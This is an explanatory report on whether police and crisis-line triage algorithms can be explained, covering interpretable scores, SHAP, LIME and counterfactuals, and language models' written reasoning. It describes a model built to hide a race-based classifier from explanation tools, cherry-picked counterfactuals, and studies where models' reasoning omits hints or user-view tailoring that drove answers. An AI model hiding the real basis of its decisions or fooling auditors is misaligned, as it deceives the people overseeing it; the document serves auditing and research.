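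Nobody can rule this out by studying the formula. Newer records might not help either, because the force learns the outcomes only of the cases it chose to follow up, a problem known as selective labels. It could investigate a random sample of low-scoring cases to find out what it is missing. In *Hold them or fold them*, McFadzien and Sherman (2021) used a randomised experiment to demonstrate a way of keeping the number of wrongly closed cases low. There is some reason to worry about effort in Kent. KentOnline quoted an inspection report that called the number of crimes the force solves after investigation "unacceptably low", though the article's extracts do not mention EBIT.

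Jorgensen and colleagues asked a workshop of police officers, community representatives and academics to assess this use of AI, with EBIT as the example. Of the five groups that rated it, three called the risk unacceptable and two called it medium. The participants had read an information sheet that listed biased past effort and differences in reporting habits among the risks, so their ratings are not independent evidence that either problem exists. A victim who asks for a review of a closed case may still want to raise these problems, even if she accepts every step of the calculation.

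### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In 2019, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She uses "black box" to mean a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

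Her first argument concerns post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. If such an explanation always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. So the explanation must sometimes be wrong. Even if it is right for 90% of people, a suspect cannot know whether he is in the other 10%.

Her second argument is that organisations often gain nothing by accepting this. She argues that complex models seldom do much better than carefully built simple ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in columns, such as age and number of previous offences. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable. A readable model also makes mistakes in the data easier to find, which can improve accuracy.

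Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, a short list of rules predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also made a milder proposal, to require organisations introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

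The first argument is strong, although an approximate explanation can still be useful to someone who knows how often it fails. The second is an empirical claim that may be true for some tasks but not others. Re-arrest is a favourable example for Rudin because no model predicts it well. Jorgensen and colleagues put the accuracy of the best models at just under 70%, so a complex model has little room to outperform a simple one.

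### Linking romance frauds under the police Covenant

In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, published the Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing. Its principles are that police AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. In *Statistical Crime Linkage*, Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) take "explainable" to cover how an algorithm reached its output and what its user can learn from that output. They take "transparent" to mean that outside experts can examine, understand and test the method.

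The team applied these two principles to software that estimates whether two crimes have the same offender. They used 361 reports of romance fraud, in which a person pretends to be in love to get money. Researchers read each report and recorded whether each of 400 features was present, and 51 features remained after data cleaning. Police knew the suspect in 61 cases, which make 1,830 possible pairs, and about 5% of those pairs shared a suspect. The team compared 12 statistical methods on 366 test pairs, 18 of which shared a suspect.

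The table shows five of the methods. The second-to-last column gives the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen linked pair above an unlinked one, so 50% is no better than chance. The researchers assigned the grades themselves.

| Method | Linked pairs found | Unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | Ranks a linked pair higher | Explainable / transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one input | 28% | 12% | 54% | Adequate / adequate |
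| Elastic net (a restrained regression) | 6% | 0.3% | 37% | Moderate / adequate |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 67% | 55% | 54% | Adequate / adequate |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 72% | 45% | 59% | Adequate / moderate |
| Support vector machine, with filtered and resampled data | 83% | 55% | 50% | Moderate / moderate |

Judd and colleagues recommend the support vector machine, which separates linked from unlinked pairs with a boundary in a space of many dimensions. It found 15 of the 18 linked pairs, compared with five for logistic regression. But it flagged 190 unlinked pairs, so only about 7% of the pairs it flagged were linked. The researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the test pairs, so the figures probably overstate how well all of the methods perform. They also split the data by pair rather than by victim, so the same victims almost certainly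 appeared in both the training and test data.

The grades are open to question too. The researchers describe the support vector machine as explainable and transparent, yet they grade its explainability as only "limited" on its own and "moderate" with a post hoc method. They justify XGBoost's higher grade partly by saying it produces a single decision tree, but XGBoost normally sums the outputs of many trees, and the version they tested ran for 300 rounds.

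The study is weak evidence that readable models perform much worse in police work, because no method ranked the pairs of cases much better than chance. The logistic regression had learned essentially nothing from the similarity between two cases, which is visible in its two numbers, an intercept of −2.96 and a weight of −0.0833 for similarity. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, as the paper defines it, two frauds with nothing in common have an estimated 4.9% chance of sharing an offender, and two identical frauds have a 4.6% chance. The same failure would be much harder to spot in a support vector machine that depends on 1,313 stored examples.

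Judd and colleagues cite a more informative earlier comparison, which used a large set of sexual assaults from five countries. Logistic regression ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one 87% of the time, and the best Bayesian method did so 91% of the time. The loss of four percentage points is modest, but it could matter to a victim whose attacker the better model would have found. So Rudin's claim roughly holds here, and her milder proposal looks sensible because it would require a police force to measure the loss before accepting a black box.

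### Free text, voices and faces

The main objection to Rudin is that much of what police and crisis lines need to rank is not tabular data. A logistic regression could give each pixel in a photograph a weight, but a reader could not interpret the weights, and they would stop working if the person turned their head. Voices raise the same difficulty. Text is somewhat easier because a reader can understand a weight for a word or phrase. But single words mislead, as Crisis Text Line's word list did with "not suicidal", and a model that handles many combinations of words soon has too many weights to follow.

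EBIT and the fraud study both began with free text and avoided the problem by having people read it first. This is practical for a minor assault case that can wait a day, but if crisis-line staff had to read and code every message before it was ranked, they would already have done much of the work the ranking was meant to save.

Staff also make judgements when they code a case, and the formula cannot show the reasons for them. In EBIT, a late report with a named suspect, a supportive victim and CCTV scores 0.44 without a cooperative witness and 0.54 with one. The case may therefore depend on whether a member of staff counts a hesitant neighbour as cooperative.

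For images, Rudin proposes building networks that show their comparisons. One such network identifies a bird by matching parts of its photograph to parts of training photographs, so a person can see which wing or beak it relied on. A similar system for faces could show an officer which features it had matched, but a neural network would still calculate their similarity using numbers the officer could not interpret.

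## Explanations computed afterwards for learned models

Software that ranks messages, voices or faces usually uses a neural network, and nobody can check a network's score with a calculator, as a victim could with a score from Kent's EBIT. Several methods run the network many times on altered inputs to estimate which parts of the input mattered. They can produce an explanation for almost any model, but the explanation doesn't always reflect how the model reached its score.

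### Why a network has no readable rule

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) trained a typical network on chats from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for people up to age 25. A language model already trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text converts each message into a list of 768 numbers. A second network processes these lists in order, updating a summary of the conversation as it goes. A third converts the summary into three probabilities, one for each level of suicide risk.

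An engineer could print all these calculations, but they would explain very little, because nothing in training makes any single number inside the model correspond to an idea such as "has a plan". Training adjusts millions of these numbers together until the outputs match the labels.

Words have no fixed weights in the krisenchat network either. In EBIT, a named suspect adds 3.464 in every case, whereas the krisenchat network computes different numbers for "not" depending on the words around it. This is how a network can tell "not suicidal" from "suicidal", which Crisis Text Line's word list could not do, but it also means that nobody can give a single weight for "not".

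### Shapley values and SHAP

Thomas and colleagues explained their network with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), one of the most popular methods. SHAP gives each word an attribution, which is a number stating how much that input contributed to the score, according to a given method. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide winnings among players who earned them together. SHAP treats the words as players and the score as the winnings. In principle, it adds the words to an empty message one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when each word arrives:

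$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is any group of words that excludes word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

In an invented example, a network scores messages that may contain "not", "safe" or both:

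| Words present | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.10 |
| "safe" | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.80 |

A texter writes "not safe". If "not" arrives first, it changes nothing, and "safe" then adds 0.70. If "safe" arrives first, it lowers the risk by 0.05, and "not" then adds 0.75. The averages are

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \frac{0 + 0.75}{2} = 0.375, \qquad \phi_{\text{safe}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.05}{2} = 0.325$$

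The SHAP values add up to 0.70, exactly the rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.80. This property, called completeness, is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it means the explanation accounts for the whole score.

But a counsellor who sees +0.325 next to "safe" will conclude that the word signals danger, although on its own it lowers the risk by 0.05. "Not" contributes nothing on its own. The combination of the two words adds another 0.75, which the formula splits equally between them because the explanation lists only single words.

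Real messages are longer, and twenty words can be present or absent in over a million combinations, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a common version, KernelSHAP, which fits the values by weighted regression and fills in each "absent" input from a set of background examples. Somebody has to choose those examples, and a message may get different attributions depending on whether it is compared with an empty message, an average one or one from a calm texter.

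### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the task as

$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{x'} \bigl[f(x') - g(x')\bigr]^2\, \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the linear model, and $x'$ is an altered copy of the case $x$. The term $\pi_x(x')$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises a linear model that uses many inputs. KernelSHAP solves a problem of the same form, but takes its weights from game theory, while LIME's are a matter of judgement.

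Suppose that in the two-word example a copy with one word missing counts half as much as the full message, and a copy with both missing counts a quarter (these weights are also invented). Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting line gives "not" 0.50 and "safe" 0.45. These no longer add up to 0.70, and the line predicts an impossible risk of −0.23 for an empty message. The counsellor can roughly infer from them that removing either word would lower the score a lot, but "safe" still looks like a sign of danger.

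A counterfactual explanation works better here. If staff act on scores above 0.5, the line would not have flagged the message without "not" (score 0.05) or without "safe" (score 0.10). Anyone with access to the model can check both statements by running it again. Together, they show that the message was flagged only because it contained both words.

However, the organisation can choose which true statement to give, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies this choice as an opportunity for manipulation. For example, a police force might truthfully tell a burglary victim that it would have investigated if she had reported the crime the same day. It might also be true that it would have investigated if an officer had collected the CCTV footage, but the force would probably prefer to give the first explanation because it draws attention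 to the victim's delay rather than the officer's omission.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that organisations publish in advance which causal routes to a decision they consider acceptable, then sign a record of the explanation for each case. This would make it harder to choose a convenient explanation afterwards. However, the method depends heavily on the published causal diagram. In a test on synthetic credit applicants, it detected direct discrimination by gender, but missed it almost completely when the diagram left out the direct route from gender to the decision.

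### What the krisenchat study found

Thomas and colleagues' final dataset had 1,348 chat sessions from November 2021 to April 2022 with people aged 14 to 25. Three trained raters labelled each session using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical measure, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers merged the scale's levels into three classes: not suicidal, suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide) and advanced suicidal engagement (considering a method, intending to act, preparing or having made an attempt).

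They used 1,011 sessions for training and 337 for testing. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random session from a class above a random session from outside it. The network averaged 0.89 across the three classes, compared with 0.77 for a baseline that represents each word by the same numbers whatever its context. The network's accuracy was 79%, compared with 61% for the baseline.

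The network recognised nearly all the non-suicidal sessions. This was partly because the researchers had read those sessions and replaced any that mentioned suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, which removed the borderline cases. The network was worse at telling the two suicidal classes apart, a distinction a crisis line needs when it has to choose between two suicidal texters. It put 28% of the advanced sessions in a less serious class. It also put about a third of the ideation sessions in the advanced class, as calculated from the published precision figures.

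SHAP linked suicidal ideation to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem, isolation and an emphasis on problems. The advanced class had similar features, along with absolutist language and frequent references to lethal methods and injuries. Negation is hard to interpret because an attribution for "not" may belong to whatever the texter negated. Thomas and colleagues warn that words have no fixed effect in this kind of network, which limits how far the attributions generalise.

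The individual explanations use synthetic chats to protect privacy. In the example for the advanced class, the texter denies having a specific plan, which reads more like ideation under the study's definitions. The attributions do not show whether the network interpreted the denial correctly.

### What the krisenchat study supports

The network classified finished sessions of up to about two hours, and the researchers excluded sessions that were too short to assess or ended early. A system that ranks waiting texters would have to work from their opening messages. In the synthetic non-suicidal chat, the influential passages were calming statements from the second half of the conversation, which would not exist yet at that point. The AUC of 0.89 is therefore good evidence that the network can sort transcripts, but much weaker evidence that it can identify which waiting texter should be answered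 first.

The study also has statistical problems. The researchers enlarged the test set from 337 to 420 sessions by randomly duplicating sessions from the rarer classes, so some texters count more than once and the mix of classes differs from what counsellors see. They also used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates the results. For suicidal ideation, the paper gives an AUC of 0.85 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 0.86. This must be an error, because the lower end is above the upper end, so the uncertainty for that class is unknown. Thomas and colleagues say that the network needs recalibration before clinical use. Four of the eight authors work or have worked for krisenchat.

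Thomas and colleagues support the explanations by citing earlier research that also links first-person pronouns and absolutist words to suicidal thoughts. This makes the explanations plausible, but a network could reach its scores in some other way and still get attributions that look sensible to a psychologist. One way to test faithfulness is to delete the words with the highest attributions and check whether the score changes more than when random words are deleted. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, describes a 2019 benchmark called ROAR, in which many popular methods identified important inputs no better than chance. Thomas and colleagues don't report a faithfulness test, or whether counsellors made better or faster decisions when they could see the highlighted words.

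Thomas and colleagues also interpret one attribution in two opposite ways. A synthetic chat contained a misspelled German phrase meaning "broke up", and SHAP gave it little importance. They first take this as a sign that the network handles typing errors well, but later say it shows that the network has difficulty with misspelled language. Correcting the spelling and running the network again would take seconds and would help to show which interpretation is right.

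### Psychological word lists at Sahar

Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, started from theories of suicide rather than relying only on patterns learned from the data. They compiled phrases for 20 psychological themes, such as hopelessness and self-harm, and used them in training a neural network on chats from Sahar, an Israeli crisis service. The paper gives the number of chats as 17,654 in some places and 17,564 in others. Sahar's volunteers had marked 3,097 of them as showing suicide risk.

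On the test data, the network found 78% of the at-risk chats, and 69% of the chats it flagged were at risk. A more conventional model given only the themes found 55%, with similar precision. The difference in AUC was about 16 percentage points, compared with four between logistic regression and the best method in the sexual assault comparison. This is fairly strong evidence that requiring readable inputs can make predictions much worse when the data are free text.

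Grimland and colleagues also wanted to open the "black box" of the network, but the analysis they report does not explain how the network works. It is a logistic regression of the volunteers' labels on the themes, and it does not use the network's output. In this regression, hopelessness was associated with roughly double the odds that a volunteer had marked a chat as at risk, and a history of suicide attempts with 72% higher odds. Both associations were already present in the first fifth of the chat, which is encouraging for triage.

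Even a readable result like this can be misleading. Mentions of bullying were associated with 19% lower odds of suicide risk, possibly because bullying brings many people to Sahar who are distressed but not suicidal. It would be a serious mistake to move bullied children down the queue because of this association.

Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Suicide Risk Detection*, ran similar regressions separately by gender and by age. Previous attempts and hopelessness were the strongest predictors in every group. Loneliness was a consistent predictor among women and, of the age groups, only among people over 40. A crisis line could use these differences to choose which groups to check for missed cases, but they do not explain any network's score.

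A newer approach trains the model to pick out the supporting phrases. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes a public competition in which entrants had to give each social media post a risk level, mark the words that justify it and identify which of 24 clinical factors the post contains. Hu, Tung and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Risk Prediction* that their system scored 0.81 for risk levels and 0.76 for phrases in a similar challenge. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The phrase score appears to measure agreement with human annotators. It is not evidence of faithfulness, because a model could mark the phrases an annotator would choose and still base the risk level on something else.

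### Priority from the sound of a voice

Decisions based on the sound of a voice are harder still to explain, because the input contains no words to highlight. Rana, Higgins and colleagues trained a network on the sound of 377 calls to an Australian mental health line and tested it on another 82 (*Feasibility of Mental Health Triage Call Priority Prediction Using Machine Learning*, 2024). It correctly identified 35 of the 38 high-priority calls and wrongly raised the priority of four of the other 44. They report a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two groups) of 92%.

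The test included only 38 high-priority calls, so the true success rate for such calls could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 97%. The high-priority category also ranges from callers who need an emergency response immediately to callers who need contact within 72 hours, so the network could not be used to decide which of two urgent callers to answer first. The paper is an unfinished preprint with "XX" in place of the number and average age of the callers.

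The prototype's screen displays a priority level and the network's confidence in it, but no reasons. Rana and colleagues say that clinicians and patients need to understand what a recommendation is based on, but their design gives neither group a way to do so. An attribution might mark the two seconds of audio that raised the score, but a clinician would still have to guess whether the cause was a sob, a pause or noise on the line.

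Researchers can rule out some explanations without seeing inside the network. For example, the network must be doing more than telling men from women. Men made 44% of the high-priority calls and 43% of the rest, so a network that had learned only that distinction would have done little better than chance.

### Methods that disagree

A police force or crisis line that tries two explanation methods may get two different explanations. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered this problem in their daily work. According to a summary of that paper's experiments in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the typical correlation between different methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5.

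*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also offers the best reply, which is that much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods compute different quantities. In the two-word example, SHAP gives "not" 0.375 and LIME gives it 0.50, and both calculations are correct. The paper recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output using the same inputs, then that they use the same baseline, and then that each has run long enough to be accurate. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't settle which quantity a police force should give a suspect.

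Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that even when models make the same predictions, SHAP can attribute those predictions to different inputs.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that some of this is unavoidable when inputs are strongly related. Suppose a police model uses both a person's number of arrests and their age at first arrest. Because the two are related, one version of the model might rely mainly on the first and another, equally accurate, mainly on the second. If the force retrains the model and one version replaces the other, a ranking of the inputs by importance must either change or be wrong about one version, unless it leaves these two inputs unranked.

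The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable attribution rankings in 68% of them. The paper recommends averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. Its core proof is short and convincing, and was checked by computer. Averaging suits a general statement about what a type of model tends to use. It is less useful to a suspect, because the average may not describe the model that scored him.

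Explanations may also be less reliable for some people than for others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared explanation quality by gender across many combinations of models, datasets and quality measures. Quality differed significantly in 59% of combinations for SHAP and 57% for LIME. A crisis line that checked only the average quality of its explanations could therefore miss that they work badly for one group.

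### Explanations that hide a biased model

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by feeding it altered records, and these often look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues demonstrated how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. They took records of 6,172 defendants from the Florida data on COMPAS and built a classifier that used only race, labelling every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They then trained a second model to tell real records from altered ones, and combined the two:

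$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the racist classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one that uses an irrelevant, made-up feature. Real defendants get predictions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly probe $\psi$, so their explanations look innocent. Slack and colleagues had similar success with data on violent crime in American communities and with data on German loan applicants, where they used gender instead of race.

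Researchers have since found partial defences. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests a quality measure that scored correct explanations above manipulated ones under the same kind of attack. But a supplier who knows about a defence can try to design around it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an overview of this research, cites a proof that such deception remains possible as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

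An auditor could expose this particular trick more simply by running the classifier on real defendants' records and comparing the results by race. This would reveal the bias because the classifier has to discriminate on real records for the deception to serve any purpose.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even an honest, perfectly calculated attribution can be the same for two networks that score other messages differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second crisis line uses a network in which "not" always adds 0.375 and "safe" always adds 0.325 to a starting risk of 0.10. The message "not safe" scores 0.80 on both networks, and SHAP gives its words identical attributions. But the message "safe" scores 0.05 on the first network and 0.425 on the second. A counsellor who saw only the score and attributions for "not safe" could not tell which network had produced them.

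Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two claims about how a model behaves near a particular case, for example that raising an input would raise the score or that it would lower it. For any decision rule based on the attribution alone, the worst-case success rates satisfy

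$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects the second kind of behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it recognises the first. A coin toss achieves equality, so in the worst case the attribution adds nothing. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the case but have the same attribution there. It assumes that the inputs can take many values, so it doesn't strictly cover inputs that record only whether a word is present, though the two crisis lines have the same problem.

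Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks do better than the worst case by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether the output was sensitive to an input at all, and which direction to change an input to raise the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP did about as well as guessing. LIME and some other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image datasets contained digits, clothes and everyday objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about faces. Still, an officer should be wary of a heat map that is meant to show which features produced a facial recognition match.

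Attributions still have some uses despite these results. For a linear model, all of the methods recover the behaviour exactly, and an attribution may give an engineer a hint about where to look for a fault. But the results do mean that a police force or crisis line should not present an attribution as proof that a model ignored race or that a particular word put a texter at the back of the queue.

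Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of any of ten inputs on a score, provided the score does not change too abruptly as the inputs vary. Questions about text can need fewer runs. Four are enough to reconstruct the whole table for "not" and "safe", and an auditor could repeat them across thousands of real messages in an afternoon. A texter without access to the model cannot run any of these tests.

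## Reasons written by language models

Staff have to interpret a SHAP value themselves, whereas a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can give its reasons in fluent English. They can ask it to summarise a crime report or assess a texter, and to explain its answer. The model generates these reasons in the same way as the answer itself, so they may not accurately describe how it reached that answer.

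### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one. Suppose a crisis line instructs a model to give each texter a risk level and then a reason, and the model produces "High. The texter has tablets and is alone." The model produced "High" before it began the second sentence, so that sentence cannot have caused the rating. It produced the second sentence as a plausible continuation of a text that contained the message and the word "High". It could not consult a record of why it had produced "High" because no such record exists.

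Having the model write its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the risk level helps somewhat. The model then computes the risk level from text that includes this reasoning. But that text also includes the original message, and the risk level may depend on something in the message that the reasoning omits, such as the texter's spelling.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes one way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and see what answer the model gives at that point. If the answer stops changing early on, the later sentences probably justify a conclusion the model would have reached without them.

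### Victoria Police's summaries

Victoria Police, in Australia, use generative AI to rewrite crime reports. According to iTnews' *Vic Police uses AI to reformat community-submitted crime reports*, the public make about 150,000 non-urgent reports a year through a contact centre that the outsourcing company Serco runs. About 80% come by phone, and the centre's staff write each one up as a short narrative for officers. The rest come through an online form. For these, a staff member can now press a button to have the software combine the form's fields into what Inspector Matt Henderson called a "word picture". The staff member then refers the report to officers.

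Henderson estimated that saving three minutes on each of the 150,000 reports would add up to about 8,000 hours a year. But the button works on online reports, so at three minutes each the saving is nearer to 1,500 hours. That could grow, since the force wants more people to report online. The new form also covers more serious matters, including burglary and motor vehicle theft, according to techpartner.news' *Victoria Police refreshes online reporting*.

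Thorpe (2026), in *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI*, criticises the force for waiting months to tell the public. She also worries about wording, because a victim who "claims" something in a summary sounds less credible than one who "states" it. The concern is reasonable, but Thorpe gives no example of a Victorian summary that went wrong, and neither she nor iTnews gives an error rate.

Leaving out a fact could do more harm than using a loaded verb. In a hypothetical case, a woman reports online that a stranger punched her outside a shop. She adds that she has since recognised him on Facebook and gives his name. A language model's summary reads "Victim was punched by a man she did not know." The summary is true, but it omits his name, the most useful fact in her report.

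Suppose staff then used the summary to answer the eight questions in Kent's EBIT, and recorded that there was no named suspect. If she reported the assault promptly and supports a prosecution, her case would score 0.06, too low for automatic investigation, instead of 0.67. SHAP or LIME would correctly attribute the low score to the lack of a named suspect, and an auditor who checked the formula would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake happened before the score was calculated.

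iTnews does not describe any scoring of Victoria's summaries. Still, officers who read a summary have to decide how much effort the case deserves, and the missing name could affect their decision in the same way.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular answer. They then look at the cases where the answer changes to match the hint. If the reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it has left out something that influenced the answer.

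Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they arranged the answers in a pattern or attributed one of them to an authority. This shifted the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern or the authority. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint on two newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

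Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. He gave each one 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. The five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

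How often the reasoning mentioned the hint depended heavily on the kind of hint: 79.4% of the time for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer by the same model. This should worry police, because an officer who types "We think it was the ex-partner" before asking for an assessment is giving the model a hint much like the professor's opinion.

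The measured rates vary between experiments and judging methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double its rate in Chen's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his test counted more things as a mention and that the model itself may have changed. A second automated method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. A police force therefore shouldn't quote any of these figures as the chance that a particular explanation is complete.

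Which text staff can see also matters. Young used a cruder keyword count and found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning drafts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A counsellor who saw only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures.

Asking a language model for its reasoning may not help. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 test items meant to elicit it. None of the other models tested did this. The researchers defined this kind of refusal by reading GPT-5's responses, which may partly explain the extreme result.

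### Contradictions and decisions about people

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same problem in ordinary questions, because planted hints are artificial. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. One answer has to be yes and the other no, but Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. Its stated reason for the first answer was that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat is in the southern. Its stated reason for the second was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

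A language model may contradict itself when it is asked to compare two things and then asked again with the two swapped. Either of its arguments might convince someone who saw only one of them. One study, using fairly strict criteria, found such contradictions in 13.5% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The researchers suspect that models lean towards yes or no and then produce arguments to fit, though they can't rule out that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. A crisis line could run a similar check by asking a model whether texter A needs help more urgently than texter B, then asking whether B needs it more urgently than A.

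The evidence closest to triage comes from decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models accept or reject applicants for jobs, loans and university places. They changed one detail of an application at a time, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasons cited that detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, even though the applicants' finances were the same. Its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications, the reasons described the same debts as an insurmountable problem in the rejected version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one.

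These effects are small. In hiring, the uncited effects mostly favoured women and Black candidates, by about three to five points, and they may be different in policing. But an applicant who received only the explanation about debt could not find out that religion had made a difference.

### The newest models

Newer models still don't always mention what influenced their answers. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. But when using a hint required working something out, most models rarely followed it without showing the working.

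Written reasoning is more likely to reveal the basis of a model's decision when the task requires long reasoning, and triage may not require it. A model can probably classify "I've taken all my tablets" as high-risk without writing any intermediate steps, so the reasons it writes need not include the real basis for the classification.

Models also mention information less often when they retrieve it from elsewhere, as a police system might when it looks up earlier calls from an address. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. They added material that revealed the user's own views. If a fraction $c$ of answers follow those views, and the reasoning states an intention to tailor the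 answer in a fraction $v$ of those, the rate of unstated tailoring is

$$u = c(1-v)$$

For every model, $u$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the material came from a retrieved document than when the same text was in the user's message. Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common with material in the user's message. An organisation can't rely on such an instruction to make a model's reasons complete.

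### Reading a model's internals

An alternative to reading a model's written reasons is to examine its internal numbers. Researchers have had some success with probes, which are small models trained to detect one thing in those numbers. Mirtaheri and Belkin found in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) that, before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would use a hint. The probe did as well as a second language model that read all the reasoning. But someone has to decide what a probe should look for and usually needs labelled examples to train it. Probes are therefore more useful to an auditor checking for a specific problem than to a suspect who wants to know why software flagged him.

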